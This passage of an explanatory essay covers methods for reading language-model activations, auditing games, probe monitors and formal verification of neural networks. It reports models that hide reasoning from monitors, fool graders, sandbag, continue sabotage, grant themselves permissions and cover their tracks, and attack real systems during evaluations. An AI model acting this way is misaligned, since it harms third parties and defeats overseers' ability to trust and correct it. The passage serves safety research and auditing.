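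The same approach works for the labels in attribution graphs. An early version of probe prompting, described in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, grouped features by how they responded to a set of related prompts. Its diagrams had an average replacement score of 0.53. This score measures how much of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through features rather than unexplained error terms, but not whether the labels are right. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* therefore tested the labels with 45,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B that swapped one entity for another, much like replacing Texas with California. The labelled groups had the predicted effect in all four subject areas. The researchers could predict the effects because the subjects were factual, so they knew which answer each swap should produce. To test a group labelled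 "deception", researchers would first have to decide what the model should do differently when the group is turned down.

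## Can a model's unwritten reasoning be read from its activations?

The chain of thought is the easiest place to look for a model's reasons, because anyone can read it. It also has to carry some of the reasoning, because a model processes each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and a calculation too long for one pass must continue through the tokens the model writes. But a pass through dozens of layers can include several reasoning steps that never appear in the text, and there are signs that recent models take such steps.

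### Reasoning missing from the transcript

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, has separate sections on "unverbalized" awareness of evaluations and graders, meaning awareness that the model never writes down. hugobowne's *Overview*, a summary of the card, reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural audits. Its activations also revealed reasoning about graders that was absent from its written reasoning, including cases where it planted false variables to fool an automatic check. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, it had the highest stealth rate, about 4 to 5%, because it kept the side task out of its written reasoning.

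In another test, models took over a task after someone had already taken small steps to compromise the research. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, an early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, it was also much more likely to act in ways its written reasoning did not reflect. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card for its successor Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports even stronger covert capabilities. Anthropic does not think they are strong enough to invalidate its safety arguments.

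These results are worrying, but they don't establish a trend because they come from different tests. SHADE-Arena also measures what a model can hide when asked to, which may differ from what it hides in ordinary use. Any count of unwritten thoughts is only as reliable as the method used to read them from the activations.

### Decoding a middle layer as if it were the last

The simplest readout is the logit lens. At the end of a transformer, a fixed matrix W_U converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the residual stream h at a middle layer:

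logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U·norm(h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, as the model does before its final step. If the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a middle layer might give a high score to "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent words by the same directions as the last layer. This is roughly true near the end of the network but much less true earlier. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and in the last layer (0, 1) represents "spider" and (1, 0) represents "the". If a middle layer stores "spider" as (1, 0) and later layers convert it to (0, 1), the logit lens will wrongly give "the" for the middle layer, with no sign of the error in its output.

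The tuned lens is meant to fix this by using a separate conversion for each layer, trained so that every readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that it tends to "skip ahead" to the answer. On the spider prompt, it might read "8" from a layer that represents only "spider" so far, because "spider" is a good predictor of "8". The training rewards readouts that match the final output, and intermediate steps usually don't match it.

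### Probes and their labels

A linear probe usually turns its weighted sum of the activations x into the probability that some property is present:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for examples without it.

A probe can classify all its training examples correctly and still have the wrong label. Suppose one activation is 1 when a statement is a lie, and another is 1 when the statement comes from a story. If every lie in the training set comes from a story and no true statement does, lies give (1, 1) and true statements give (0, 0). A probe with weights of 6 and 6 and a constant of −6 then assigns lies a 99.8% probability of being lies and true statements a 0.2% probability. But it assigns 50% both to a lie outside a story, which gives (1, 0), and to a true statement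 inside one, which gives (0, 1). The probe responds as strongly to stories as to lies, and its training results would not reveal this.

Testing the probe on examples unlike the training set would catch this fault. Researchers can also train the same kind of probe on shuffled labels. If it learns those nearly as well, its accuracy on the real labels reflects the probe's flexibility more than the network. Google DeepMind tried limiting probes to SAE features, but this did not help. Researchers still need to intervene on the activations to show that the model uses the information.

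### Asking a second model

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, so each new question needs a new training set. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. They replace some tokens in the oracle's input with those activations, add a question in ordinary language, and train the oracle on cases where they know the answer. They can then ask it questions that were not in the training set, such as whether the other model is hiding something.

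The oracle is a language model, so it tends to answer even when it has no grounds to, and it may guess from what is usual in such cases. It may also reach the right answer through its own reasoning, because activations contain a good deal of the text the model under study was reading. An oracle that recovers "the animal that spins webs" can work out "spider" even if that model never did.

A fair test therefore needs an answer that nobody could infer from the text. Researchers can train a model to keep a secret word, record its activations on prompts that never mention the word, and ask the oracle to name the word. They should also give the oracle activations from a model without this training, recorded on the same prompts. If the oracle names the same word again, it is guessing. Passing both tests would be good evidence that the oracle can detect secret words, but weaker evidence that it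 can detect plans to deceive, which may be very different from the cases in its training.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs no labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE with a passage of text in place of the list of features. One language model, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together, with a higher reward the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

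Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains why its method tests descriptions of activations indirectly. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly, but a computer can easily measure how close two activations are.

A reconstructed activation can closely match the original even when the description is wrong. Suppose the activation (1, 0) means "spider" and (0, 1) means "ant". If the verbalizer writes "ant" for the first and "spider" for the second, and the reconstructor has learned the same reversed code, it will recover every activation perfectly even though every description is false. Both models start as copies of Claude, which already uses words in their ordinary sense, so a complete reversal is unlikely, but smaller departures from ordinary meaning are easier to imagine.

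Invented detail is probably the more common problem. The verbalizer might write "a spider, in a question from a hostile examiner". If the reconstructor has learned to ignore the last part, training does not penalize the invention. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer things the activation does not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase. In their evaluations, the descriptions became more informative during training. That is reassuring about descriptions on average, but an inspector may care about a single sentence, such as a claim that the model is planning something.

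Researchers could test that sentence by changing "spider" to "ant" in the description, having the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and adding the difference to the model's activations. If the model then answers "6", the word "spider" referred to something the model was using. Removing the invented examiner in the same way should change nothing. An untested description can still be a useful clue, and one helped Anthropic find the training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages.

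### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, asked more narrowly which of a model's representations the model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. For the two hidden neurons of the exclusive-or network, it is (1, −2), because a small rise in h1 raises the output by the same amount and a small rise in h2 lowers it by twice as much.

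In a language model the effects depend on the context, so the researchers average them over token positions and a thousand prompts. The result is one matrix J for each layer, and the readout is

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U·norm(J·h))

The logit lens is the special case where J changes nothing. In the two-number example, J would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the readout would correctly be "spider". Averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to output "spider" from effects specific to one prompt.

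The method gives each token in the vocabulary a direction, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors could produce any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added in positive amounts. The closest point in the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

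That small share can contain recognisable reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.5 completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens gives 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. The readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", but the model wrote only the sentence, so someone monitoring the text could not have told that it was calculating anything.

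### Does the model use what the lens shows?

The researchers tested this by measuring how much of each of two concepts' J-lens vectors an activation contained, then swapping the two amounts and leaving everything else unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the plan had also influenced the word before the rhyme. Across 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate fact, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

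Replacing the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" takes effect about 17% earlier in the network than replacing "8" with "6". This suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the "spider" vector simply contained a bit of "8", and the swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

The model can also use the same vector to answer different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changes the capital, language and continent that the model gives. Swaps were less reliable across a wider range of subjects, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They failed most often where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, and they worked poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for numbers may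 point in slightly the wrong directions. Any word could be missing from the readout for either of these reasons, so its absence is poor evidence that the model isn't thinking about the concept.

The best evidence that the J-space is special comes from an experiment with probes. For each intermediate fact, such as "China", the researchers averaged the activations on prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all such facts. They split the resulting direction into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. The table shows the share of 90 questions on which each swap produced the predicted answer.

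| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside it | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

So most of what this kind of probe detects had little direct effect on the answer. The result also shows a weakness in judging NLAs by reconstruction, since a description could account for 90% of the variance in an activation while omitting everything in the J-space, the part that seems to matter most for reasoning.

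In a training experiment that supports the same conclusion, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, where words such as "honest" now appeared in its J-space. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement. Training what the model would say about its conduct thus changed the conduct itself, as one would expect if both use some of the same representations. However, training a model directly against a readout can make the readout less informative, because the model may learn to represent the same reasoning in a form the readout misses.

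### What lies outside the J-space

Much useful computation does not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the name of the language in the J-space, for example replacing "Spanish" with "French". The model then said French when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could spot an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" had appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all these tasks, although only some of them used it. The J-lens can therefore mislead as a probe can, by showing information that plays no part in the task.

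The readout can also miss information that the model uses. Models can continue a text with line breaks in the right places, which requires tracking each line's length. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the readout, and a swap that turned lengths in the forties into lengths in the sixties did not change where the line broke. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

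This is the paper's most troubling result for verification. The model was using the information all along, but the lens showed it only when the task was to report it or reason with it. Anthropic also found that Claude still talked normally when it could not use its J-space, though it lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". An elaborate deception probably needs the kind of flexible reasoning that runs through the J-space. But a simpler harmful habit, such as adding a certain flaw to code whenever a certain phrase appears, could be as automatic as inserting a line break, and the lens might not show it.

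The tool also has narrower limitations. Each of its vectors corresponds to a single token, so its basic form has no vector for an idea that takes several tokens to express. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they switch to showing the next word of the output.

### When the readout is right and the story is wrong

Even a correct readout needs interpretation. In one experiment, researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and they began its reply for it with a claim to have detected one. The model was then most likely to name an elephant, which nobody had implanted. The J-lens had shown "elephant" while the model was still reading the prompt, so it correctly predicted the model's answer even though that answer was false.

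When the researchers did add the J-lens vector for "lightning" or another concept, the model named that concept in most trials. But someone who saw only the model's report, or only the readout, could not have distinguished the implanted concept from the elephant.

Instructions can also put words in the J-space. When the researchers told models to ignore a subject, it appeared in the readout more often than when they gave no instruction, but less often than when they told the models to think about it. A word like "trick" could therefore mean that the model plans a trick, suspects one, or is trying not to think about one. Distinguishing these possibilities takes further experiments. The J-lens does not supply a sentence connecting the words, whereas an NLA does but may make it up.

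Outsiders can examine some of this. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and Neuronpedia offers J-lens readouts for several. Anthropic ran the large experiments on its own models. Nearly all of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, as did the entity swaps on Gemma-2-2B.

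## Has looking inside found real faults?

Unlike the researchers who tested these readouts, an inspector doesn't know the answer in advance and may not know whether there is a fault to find. Researchers can imitate that position by planting a fault in a model and scoring how well other people find it. They can also study real faults that arose by accident, but then nobody can count the ones that investigators missed.

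### Planted faults

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, in which one team plants a hidden fault and other teams try to find it. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking (earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

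All four teams studied the same model, so their results are weak evidence of how often auditors would find other faults. The count also doesn't show how much internal methods contributed, since auditors can learn a lot by talking to a model. In one technique from that game, which doesn't use activations, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model may reveal in that message what it has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant.

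A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, including constant flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

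With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were black-box methods in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts, and they raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58%. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Steering towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort on them.

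White-box tools, which look inside the model, sometimes revealed what chat had missed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. However, it found it in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools. For the models that praise only Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. Having the model write the user's messages worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another, because the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic.

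These results partly reflect the agent's skill as an auditor. For example, one model hard-codes the expected answers to tests when it can't solve a programming problem. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which were closely related to the planted fault, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger auditor might have followed up on those features. But the narrow training used to plant these faults leaves traces that are unusually easy to read, so natural faults may be harder to find.

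### Auditing models that may be innocent

Every model in AuditBench has a fault, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that included sound models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared five models, two of which imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden signal. The other team had 160 person-hours to find those two, using transcripts, prompts and linear probes for deception.

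The auditors classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would get two or three right on average. They suspected all three sound models, including a small Llama model padded with layers that do nothing. They reported being confident in deploying only one model, which was sandbagging.

The probes had pointed to this model. Its deception scores were high across many of the tests, more consistently than any other model's. The auditors disregarded the scores because they couldn't establish that the probes had learned to detect deception. They had some reason for doubt, since the probes also reacted to a harmless habit, the overuse of double negatives, which the opposing team had trained into two models. The second sandbagging model's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it wasn't. After the game, the researchers checked whether the first model's high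 scores reflected deception by supplying the hidden signal, which a real auditor wouldn't have, and the scores fell.

Training helped the auditors more than probing did. In a second round, they could train each model on a single correct answer to a test question, and the sandbagger they had trusted then scored much higher. Their total still rose only to two out of five, partly because they ran out of time. Training also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice game.

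### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a case in which internal methods changed the assessment of a commercial model. Anthropic believes this was the first white-box audit of a frontier language model before release. In one test, the researchers gave the model 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in over 80% of the scenarios it wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

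Anthropic used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one on the same prompts. The features whose activations had grown most included ones for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text. This suggested that the model increasingly represented the scenarios as artificial, perhaps even when it didn't say so in its output. Fortune (2025) reported that the model had far greater "situational awareness" than earlier ones. But the UK AI Security Institute found that the model was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to. Anthropic thinks the ability may have been there all along, and that training made it more prominent.

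The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features, and the other four were differences between the model's activations on paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

Steering against any of the 14 made the model less likely to write that it was being tested. Most of them left the rate of misaligned actions at zero or between 1 and 5%, but the most effective raised it to 8 or 9%. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files, without mentioning a test. After steering, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

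A strong enough push in any direction might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also steered against ten random SAE features. Doing so reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions. The control is good but incomplete, because the random features matched the strength of the other SAE features but not that of the paired-prompt directions. The researchers adjusted the strengths by hand to get the largest effect without garbling the output. The 8 to 9% figure is the highest of 14 results obtained this way, so it probably overstates the typical effect of suppressing test awareness.

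The experiment is good evidence that the test itself partly caused the zero result. The bound of about 3% implied by 100 clean tests may therefore not hold in real use, and more tests of the same kind, however many, would not have revealed this.

The scenarios were artificial and designed to tempt Sonnet 4.5, so the result doesn't show that it misbehaves in 8% of real situations. Nor does the result reveal a hidden plan, since the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios and did not pursue aims of its own. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* stresses that the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models when the researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Its 8 or 9 failures on 100 prompts are no worse than 11, but too close to count as an improvement. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply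 makes the model's ethical principles more prominent. It can't rule out that the directions mix test awareness with good behaviour, so that subtracting them also removes some of the good behaviour. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning.

In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Much of the improvement over Sonnet 4 therefore seems real.

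Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the 100 in its main test. Outside researcher Hua thinks developers should avoid doing this (*Tim Hua's Shortform*). Anthropic dropped such scenarios from the training of Claude Opus 4.5, and similar steering then had little effect on that model's rate of misaligned actions. Hua tentatively guesses that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. But the steering may also have been too weak, since it acted on only one layer and did not completely stop the model from mentioning tests.

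It is easier to check this kind of steering on a model whose behaviour in use is already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act differently in tests and in use. They then steered it to act as it would in use, on prompts that would otherwise have triggered its test behaviour. They computed the steering direction from the model as it was before this training, so the method did not depend on knowing what behaviour they had trained into it. However, awareness of being tested may be easier to suppress when researchers train it into a model than when it develops by itself.

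### Explaining misconduct after the event

In later cases, Anthropic has used models' internals more to explain faults than to discover them. An NLA description helped trace why an early Claude Opus 4.6 answered in the wrong language, but the fault was already visible in its answers. Claude Mythos Preview once inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it lacked, then covered its tracks and described this as tidying up. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and an activation verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The model's actions support that description, and the readout adds evidence about its motive, which its own comment had misrepresented.

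A harder test came in 2026, when Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations that asked them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environments and left it open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Both searches covered what the models had written and done, not their activations.

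In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted that the model believed this, and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It later withdrew that judgement and conceded that it should not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it wrote.

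Evidence from the model's internals contributed only a little to the revision. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these (19%) an NLA description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic also used a template lens, which compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. It showed words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own.

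Another reason for caution about the 19% is that the verbalizer can add its own inferences, and the results of the model's actions often looked real. When Anthropic showed these results one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of real systems. An NLA description of a payment page as "real" might therefore reflect the verbalizer's inference about the page rather than an unspoken doubt in the model under study.

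Experiments on the model's behaviour gave stronger evidence. During the incident, the model clearly recognised only about 1% of the results as signs of the real internet, compared with the 79% it recognised out of context. When Anthropic interrupted the transcript to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged it 13% of the time, but 27% when Anthropic promised to keep its answer private.

Anthropic also edited the transcript and reran the model from the same point. Adding evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of reruns in which it said the internet was real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. Only a flat statement that it had reached a live public host stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. These results fit the NLA's signs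 of unspoken doubt but don't confirm them, because a model can interpret evidence in a biased way without holding a hidden belief.

In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into the systems of unrelated organisations. When questioned, it often said that it would not attack a real target, then carried on with its task. In 10 of 210 such answers, the NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation. Anthropic looked for the same signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, and found none. This is a sensible control, but at a rate of 10 in 210, finding none is weak evidence unless there were at least 60 or so answers of that kind. Anthropic also notes, in discussing similar results for Mythos 5, that a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for its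 view.

Understanding what Claude Opus 4.7 had done didn't require a readout of its internals. The model wrote that the website it was attacking was real, but assumed the site was part of the exercise.

Anthropic's auditing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no permitted solution. Better tools for reading activations would not have filled that gap alone, because researchers can only read activations on inputs that someone has run.

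### Probes as alarms

Developers can also run a probe continuously and stop the model whenever the score is high. The probe adds almost no computation. The residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe adds about 8,192 multiplications per token to the roughly 70 billion that the model performs. A monitor that is itself a language model needs far more computation, because it has to process everything the first model generates.

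Anthropic's released models have classifiers that stop users from hacking with Claude, and the company tested these on the first three incidents. Using probe scores for the models' actions alone, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. Many of those turns came before the model reached the public internet, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. A separate monitor, a language model that read the whole transcript, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

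The classifiers' result is less impressive than it looks because they flag hacking, and the model's task was to hack. They would have been just as likely to stop a model that attacked only its assigned target. Anthropic leaves them out of cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much.

False alarms become harder to avoid as sessions get longer. The Mythos 5 incident ran to 1,881 actions. If a probe wrongly flagged one harmless action in a thousand, independently each time, it would interrupt about 85% of harmless sessions of that length. False alarms can also far outnumber true ones when harmful sessions are rare. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 111 false alarms for every true one.

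The usual remedy is to have a monitor that uses little compute select cases for one that uses more. Anthropic's search for further incidents worked this way, though with text instead of activations. A first scan reduced about 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude then reviewed those. The second stage can remove false alarms, but it never examines cases the first stage didn't flag.

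### When finding nothing would be evidence

In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that had grown during training. It warned that its experiments were "far from airtight" and did not rule out deception. How reassuring the result is depends on how often the same comparison reveals such features in models that do deceive.

Let π be the probability, before an audit, that a model has a certain kind of fault, and let m be the miss rate, the share of such faults that the audit fails to find. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after a clean result is

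πm / (πm + 1 − π)

Suppose the probability of a fault before the audit, π, is 10%, and count every unsuccessful run in AuditBench as a miss. With the best tool, the agent missed 42% of the time, so a clean result would lower the probability of a fault to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, it missed about 78% of the time on average, so a clean result would lower the probability only to 8%. These figures overstate how much a clean result lowers the probability, because the agent knew that there was something to find and had ten guesses at it.

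Repeating an audit helps less than its miss rate suggests, because runs tend to miss the same faults. With chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but rarely noticed the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. If misses were independent, ten runs with a 42% miss rate would all fail only about once in 6,000 attempts, but more runs won't help find a fault that the method can't detect.

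To lower the probability of a fault from one in ten to one in a thousand, an audit would need a miss rate below about 0.9%. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would require auditors to find every one of about 330 planted faults, and AuditBench has 14 behaviours. The planted faults would also have to resemble the natural ones that people worry about, and to cover models trained to fool the audit. Taylor and colleagues did not let the opposing team train its models against white-box detectors, although earlier work had shown that such training can succeed. Even a perfect score in their game would therefore not have shown how often probes miss sandbagging that a model has been trained to hide from them.

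## How tightly can proof bound what a network does?

An audit can miss a fault because it runs only some inputs. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, the claim to prove is

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

A correct proof that every input in X produces an output in Y rules out every exception, and a single input in X whose output falls outside Y refutes the claim. But researchers must first define X and Y mathematically, and nobody knows how to do that for a claim such as "the model does not deceive its user".

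### Bounds for the exclusive-or network

Take the exclusive-or network again, y = h1 − 2·h2, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and let both inputs range from 0 to 1. The simplest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network:

- x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too.
- x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1.
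- y therefore lies between 0 − 2·1 = −2 and 2 − 2·0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but loose, since the true range is 0 to 1. For y to reach −2, h1 would have to be 0 while h2 is 1. The first requires inputs that add up to 0, and the second requires inputs that add up to 2. Interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same sum.

Splitting the problem at x1 + x2 = 1 gives the exact answer. If s = x1 + x2, the output is s when s ≤ 1 and 2 − s when s > 1, so it stays between 0 and 1 in both cases. The split works because the network is linear within each case, and linear formulas are easy to bound. It also relies on writing both h1 and h2 in terms of s, because bounding them with separate intervals would still give −1 to 2 in the second case.

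In a deep network, each layer starts from the previous layer's loose intervals, so the bounds can quickly become useless. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" for this reason but work well in practice.

### Why exact answers get expensive

A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ cases. With 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Many of these cases can't occur, and interval bounds often show which state a neuron is in. For inputs between 0 and 1, for instance, h1 in the exclusive-or network never switches off, so two cases were enough instead of four.

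There is probably no fast way to verify every network. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but a method that could always decide quickly whether one exists would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The underlying reason is that ReLUs can encode logic. In the problem known as 3-SAT, one has to make each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", comes out true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

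1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if that clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network also has to reject in-between values such as 0.5, and the exclusive-or network happens to be able to do this. If both of its inputs receive the same number, its output is 0 when that number is 0 or 1 and positive when it lies between them. Asking whether any input satisfies all the clauses and passes all these checks is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

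NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. *Reluplex* itself showed this with ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The method extends the simplex algorithm, a standard technique for linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, corrects them later, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved 139 of the claims and found counterexamples to the other 47.

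### Straight lines instead of cases

Those figures come from an annual contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, avoids many splits by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two straight lines, a technique called linear relaxation. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, then

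α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the exclusive-or network, z for the second neuron is s − 1, so the upper line gives h2 ≤ s/2. The output is then at least s − 2·(s/2), which is 0.

For the other end of the range, the lower line gives y ≤ s − 2α(s − 1). This bound is s when α is 0 and 2 − s when α is 1, and both can reach 2. When α is ½, the terms in s cancel and the bound is exactly 1. With the right slope, the relaxation therefore proves the true range without any splitting. The "alpha" in the tool's name refers to its search for good slopes, which uses gradients much as training does.

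In larger networks, even the best lines leave gaps, and the gaps add up. The tool then uses branch and bound. It picks an undecided neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and computes new bounds for each. The "beta" part includes the condition "this neuron is on" when computing bounds for the rest of the network. The tool drops any case in which the bounds already prove the claim and keeps splitting the others until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time. A proof covers every input in X, but if the tool runs out of time, the claim remains undecided.

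### What the best tools can handle

The table shows how alpha-beta-CROWN did on a few of the 2026 benchmarks. "Refuted" means that it found a counterexample.

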